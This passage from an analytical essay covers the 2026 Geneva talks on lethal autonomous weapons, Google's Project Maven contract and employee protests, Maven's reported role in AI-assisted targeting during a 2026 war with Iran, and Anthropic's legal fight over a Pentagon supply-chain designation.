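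The agreed wording left much unsettled. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, but the final text refers only to components "operating together". The lawyer Aurel Sari argues in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that this could cover a distant sensor merely because it can send data to a weapon. Governments might then have to give that sensor the legal review required for a new weapon.

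Other cuts to the text mattered more. Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and others secured the removal of references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the text from international law as a whole to the law of war. For a two-tier treaty, the loss of predictability matters most, because one of the ICRC's two prohibitions depends on it. The ICRC complained that this prohibition had broad support but was left out of the final text.

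### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The parties had to decide what to do with the report at their review conference in Geneva, starting on 16 November 2026. On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee had voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on them to move to negotiations. The United States, which had voted for the first resolution in 2023, voted against, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China abstained.

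The proposals for the next mandate differed widely, according to *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could easily revise such a document and apply it without waiting for ratification, that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a protocol by 2028.

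China has favoured a ban since 2018, but only on weapons with an extreme set of features, including that nobody can switch them off once they are running. Such a ban would not cover a drone that hunts people but has an off switch, so China can support it without giving up much.

Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument by the middle of the week (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how little that majority could achieve. Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day. On the last night the majority retreated from a "protocol" to an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". This no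 longer promised a treaty, but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later both phrases had been removed, and the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Under the adopted text, the experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. They are to set out how the law of war applies to these weapons and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. They also decide by consensus, so the veto will apply to that recommendation.

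Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). That is defensible compared with 2023, since the experts now have to write the instrument rather than just list what might go into it. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. The target of a treaty by the end of 2026 is now out of reach.

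### Definition, temptation or the veto

The parties agreed on a description of the weapons in September but failed to start negotiations in November. On the last night of the talks, they argued about whether to negotiate and whether to prohibit anything, and a sharper definition would not have settled either question. The description is loose, though, and governments might have fought harder over it if it had been part of a binding treaty.

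The veto explains the wording much better. Under majority voting, the conference would probably have adopted Schialer's proposal. The consensus rule let Russia and the United States block it, but does not explain why they wanted to. The military appeal of autonomous weapons probably does. The American paper defends autonomy as useful and rejects even binding regulation, which is a problem for Crootof's advice as well as for the campaigners. Governments that want to keep their options open have resisted both bans and binding regulation.

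The veto applies only within the CCW. The states that favour a treaty could write their own, as others did for landmines, or ask the General Assembly to convene negotiations by majority vote. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded them that they had another procedural option if consensus failed. So far they have preferred to stay in the CCW, because a treaty without the main military powers would bind mostly states that were not going to build these weapons. Japan told the UN in 2024 that effective rules needed the participation of every state concerned, including those with advanced technology. As 日本時事新聞 observes, a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrain Japan but not those neighbours.

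## 2017 to 2021: the Pentagon, Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began buying modern AI about half a year before the treaty talks opened in Geneva. In April 2017 Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to speed up the military's use of machine learning, because he was worried about China's progress with it. Much of the expertise was at companies that had never made weapons, and that summer the Harvard report warned of strained relations between them and the government. A year later Simonite reported on the first big dispute of this kind, between Google and its employees.

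### Labelling drone video

On 29 May 2018, Simonite (2018) reported in *Pentagon Will Expand AI Project Prompting Protests at Google* that algorithms trained under Maven were already helping American forces find possible Islamic State targets in drone video. Drones record far more video than analysts can watch, so Maven's software scanned the footage and labelled the objects it recognised, such as vehicles, buildings and people. It had learned which patterns of pixels went with which label from images that people had labelled by hand, 150,000 of them by December 2017.

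Software of this kind makes more mistakes when the landscape, light or camera angle differs from those in its training images, so analysts kept correcting its labels and retraining it. They also had to interpret what it identified, since a correct label of "truck" doesn't show who is driving or whether an attack on it would be lawful. Maven's leaders described the system as a decision aid with a human in the loop, and by that description it was not an autonomous weapon.

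By May 2018 forces were using Maven's software at about six combat locations, and the project's funding had roughly doubled that year to $131 million. The Pentagon planned to extend Maven to captured hard drives and video from high-altitude aircraft, and to use it to rank targets. It also planned a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, possibly modeled on Maven, to serve all the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Ranking targets was the most consequential of these plans, because the software would be advising on what to attack first as well as identifying what was in the picture.

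Neither Google nor the Defense Department would tell Simonite exactly what Google did for Maven. Two people familiar with the project told him that another company had built the systems in use on drone missions overseas. Google later described its part as a "limited contract", signed in September 2017, for "low-res object identification" in drone video. The contract was worth an estimated $9 million, which was small compared with Maven's budget.

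### The protest and the principles

More than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against the contract. Google answered that its work was for "non-offensive purposes", but on 1 June executives told staff that they would not renew the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that the work would continue until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019, and that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

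A week later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published principles for the company's use of AI. According to a WIRED article that Portside reposted as *Google Sets Limits on Its Use of AI but Allows Defense Work*, Google ruled out using AI for weapons, other technologies mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violates international norms. The employees had asked Google to give up all military work, but Pichai said it would look for more ways to help the armed forces in other areas. Google was then bidding for JEDI, a multibillion-dollar Pentagon cloud computing contract.

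One employee told WIRED that such rules would be hard to trust if only Google interpreted and enforced them. Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, recommended an independent ethics board. Google announced an outside advisory council in March 2019, but dissolved it about a week later after employees protested one of its members. Google's executives could therefore still interpret the principles as they saw fit, or rewrite them.

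### Other suppliers

Work told Simonite that the Pentagon would find other suppliers if Google left. Five sources told the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom, that Google's exit caused frustration, distress and even anger at the Pentagon. But the project had never depended on one company, and at least 21 have worked on it. The Intercept (2019) reported that when the contract ended, Google told its staff it had worked closely with the Pentagon on the transition. Maven's funding rose to $221 million in the 2020 fiscal year, and negotiators in Congress agreed to $250 million for 2021.

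Palantir, which makes software for combining and searching large collections of data, gained the most. According to Tom's Hardware, it took over Google's work, which has since grown into a $13 billion programme. That figure is uncertain, because in May 2025 the Pentagon set the ceiling for Palantir's main Maven contract at $1.3 billion through 2029. The larger figure either covers much more than that contract or has a misplaced decimal point. Even $1.3 billion is more than a hundred times the value of Google's contract.

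The Pentagon still wanted help from the big technology companies. Metacast's podcast episode *The Pentagon Doubles Down on AI–and Wants Help from Big Tech* (2019) describes how much the relationship had changed. In the 1960s, Defense Department money helped establish AI as a science when few others took it seriously. By 2019, the department considered AI central to national security, but companies with their own money and customers were doing much of the best work and could refuse to help.

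Google gradually stopped refusing military contracts. It dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in 2018, but Carpenter (2021), in *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts—again*, reported that it wanted a share of the replacement contract. Pichai's principles did not prevent this, since they covered weapons and surveillance but not cloud computing in general. A year later, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of the contract, which was worth up to $9 billion and covered data from unclassified to top secret (Copp and O'Brien, 2022).

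In February 2025 Google removed the passage in its AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini, its main AI model, on classified networks for "all lawful use". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) says these terms were reportedly looser than OpenAI's. Congress was far from passing its own limits, so the wording of such contracts mattered a great deal.

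More than 600 employees wrote to Pichai against the classified deal, arguing that only a refusal could prevent misuse. Their argument was reasonable, because a company can see little of what a customer does with its model on a secret network. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) judged that they had much less leverage than the protesters of 2018. They were fewer and were asking for much more. Google had given up a small experimental contract in 2018, but by 2026 it was already supplying Gemini to the Pentagon's workforce of three million on unclassified systems. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), by a former employee who opposed the deal from inside, describes how people and institutions, one after another, gave up promises about AI ethics under pressure.

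Objections inside Google still have some influence. The company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon programme to turn spoken commands into instructions for swarms of drones. Its official reason was a lack of resources, but internal records seen by Bloomberg showed that it withdrew after an ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. Work's prediction has nevertheless held up well. The protest kept Google out of Maven and delayed its return to military AI, but it didn't stop the Pentagon from getting the technology.

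### From labels to targets

Google's description of its work on Maven as non-offensive has held up badly. It was defensible in a narrow sense, because the software identified objects such as trucks and did not attack them. But Simonite's article had already connected Maven with the search for Islamic State targets and reported the plan to rank them. In June 2018 a Google spokesperson told WIRED that the company would probably turn Maven down if it came up again, because the project did not follow the spirit of the new principles. That statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the work was non-offensive.

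Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a history of Project Maven in 2026, found that its leaders intended it for targeting from the start. Internal documents used the name "Maven ATR", for automatic target recognition. It is unclear how much of this Google's executives knew when they signed the contract. They may have described their own task accurately while knowing little about the system it was for, though they should have asked what "low-res object identification" in military drone video would be used for.

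Palantir's version, the Maven Smart System, combines drone video with satellite images, radar, intercepted communications and other data on one screen. Users can approve or reject suggested targets, rank the approved ones and send them to the forces that will attack them. The Pentagon says Maven helped choose targets for American airstrikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen in 2024. Image recognition reportedly raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to about 1,000, and adding language models raised it to 5,000.

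The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post, where Simonite now edits technology coverage, reported that the system was then running on Anthropic's AI model Claude, and that it suggested targets, located them and ranked them by priority. A thousand strikes in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many officers can review targets at the same time, and planners had presumably prepared some of them before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each decision. But a person who approves targets at this pace has to rely on what the system shows, which is why a "human in the loop" is weak reassurance by itself.

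One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that Palantir said there was no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

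These accounts could all be true. If the records wrongly listed the school as a military building, software could have processed them as designed and still recommended it as a target. Old intelligence has caused such mistakes before, without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook its location for that of a Yugoslav arms agency. AI may speed up the process, leaving less time for anyone to notice that a record is out of date. The Pentagon has not released the evidence needed to tell whether that happened at Minab.

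### Anthropic's two limits

By the time the war began, Anthropic and the Pentagon were already in open conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the court's account of the dispute, from its opinion in the later lawsuit. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still ruled out using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept, but Anthropic refused on 26 February.

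American law does not prohibit autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite, so "any lawful use" would have removed Anthropic's limit on them. Anthropic objected partly on practical grounds, saying that AI was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, which leaves open the possibility that it might be one day. Its limits were also much narrower than those Google adopted in 2018. Google's old rule against technology that directly facilitates injury would almost certainly have excluded a system for choosing targets. Anthropic's terms allowed Claude to help choose targets as long as people made the decisions, so Claude's reported use in Iran did not in itself break those terms.

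The Pentagon reacted angrily to Google's refusal in 2018 and went elsewhere. In 2026 it went much further, making two threats against Anthropic. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explained the first, which was to use a Cold War law, properly called the Defense Production Act, that lets the government direct private companies to meet defence needs. The second was to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first would force the company to supply Claude and the second would mean the government refused to have it.

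On 3 March, the fourth day of the war, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems presented "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. President Trump also banned Anthropic across the government, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The company says the designation has cost it billions of dollars.

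The 180 days allowed for replacing Claude ran out on 2 September, but nine days later Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the move was still unfinished. This qualifies Work's point about other suppliers. The Pentagon could find them, and Google had signed its classified deal within two months of the designation, but a model built into working systems is hard to remove quickly.

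Anthropic sued. Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each designation. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

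The Washington majority relied on Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. That would be a serious danger if commanders depended on such a model in battle. But a contract clause can't shut down software, so the argument works only if Claude itself might refuse an order or Anthropic might cut off the service. A department worried about either could have stopped buying Claude. The designation went further by also keeping the model out of contractors' work on the department's systems.

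On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also says that Hegseth did not provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's broader warning that American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

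In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and courts often defer to the government on national security. The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November, and until it acts, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under the designation that the panel upheld.
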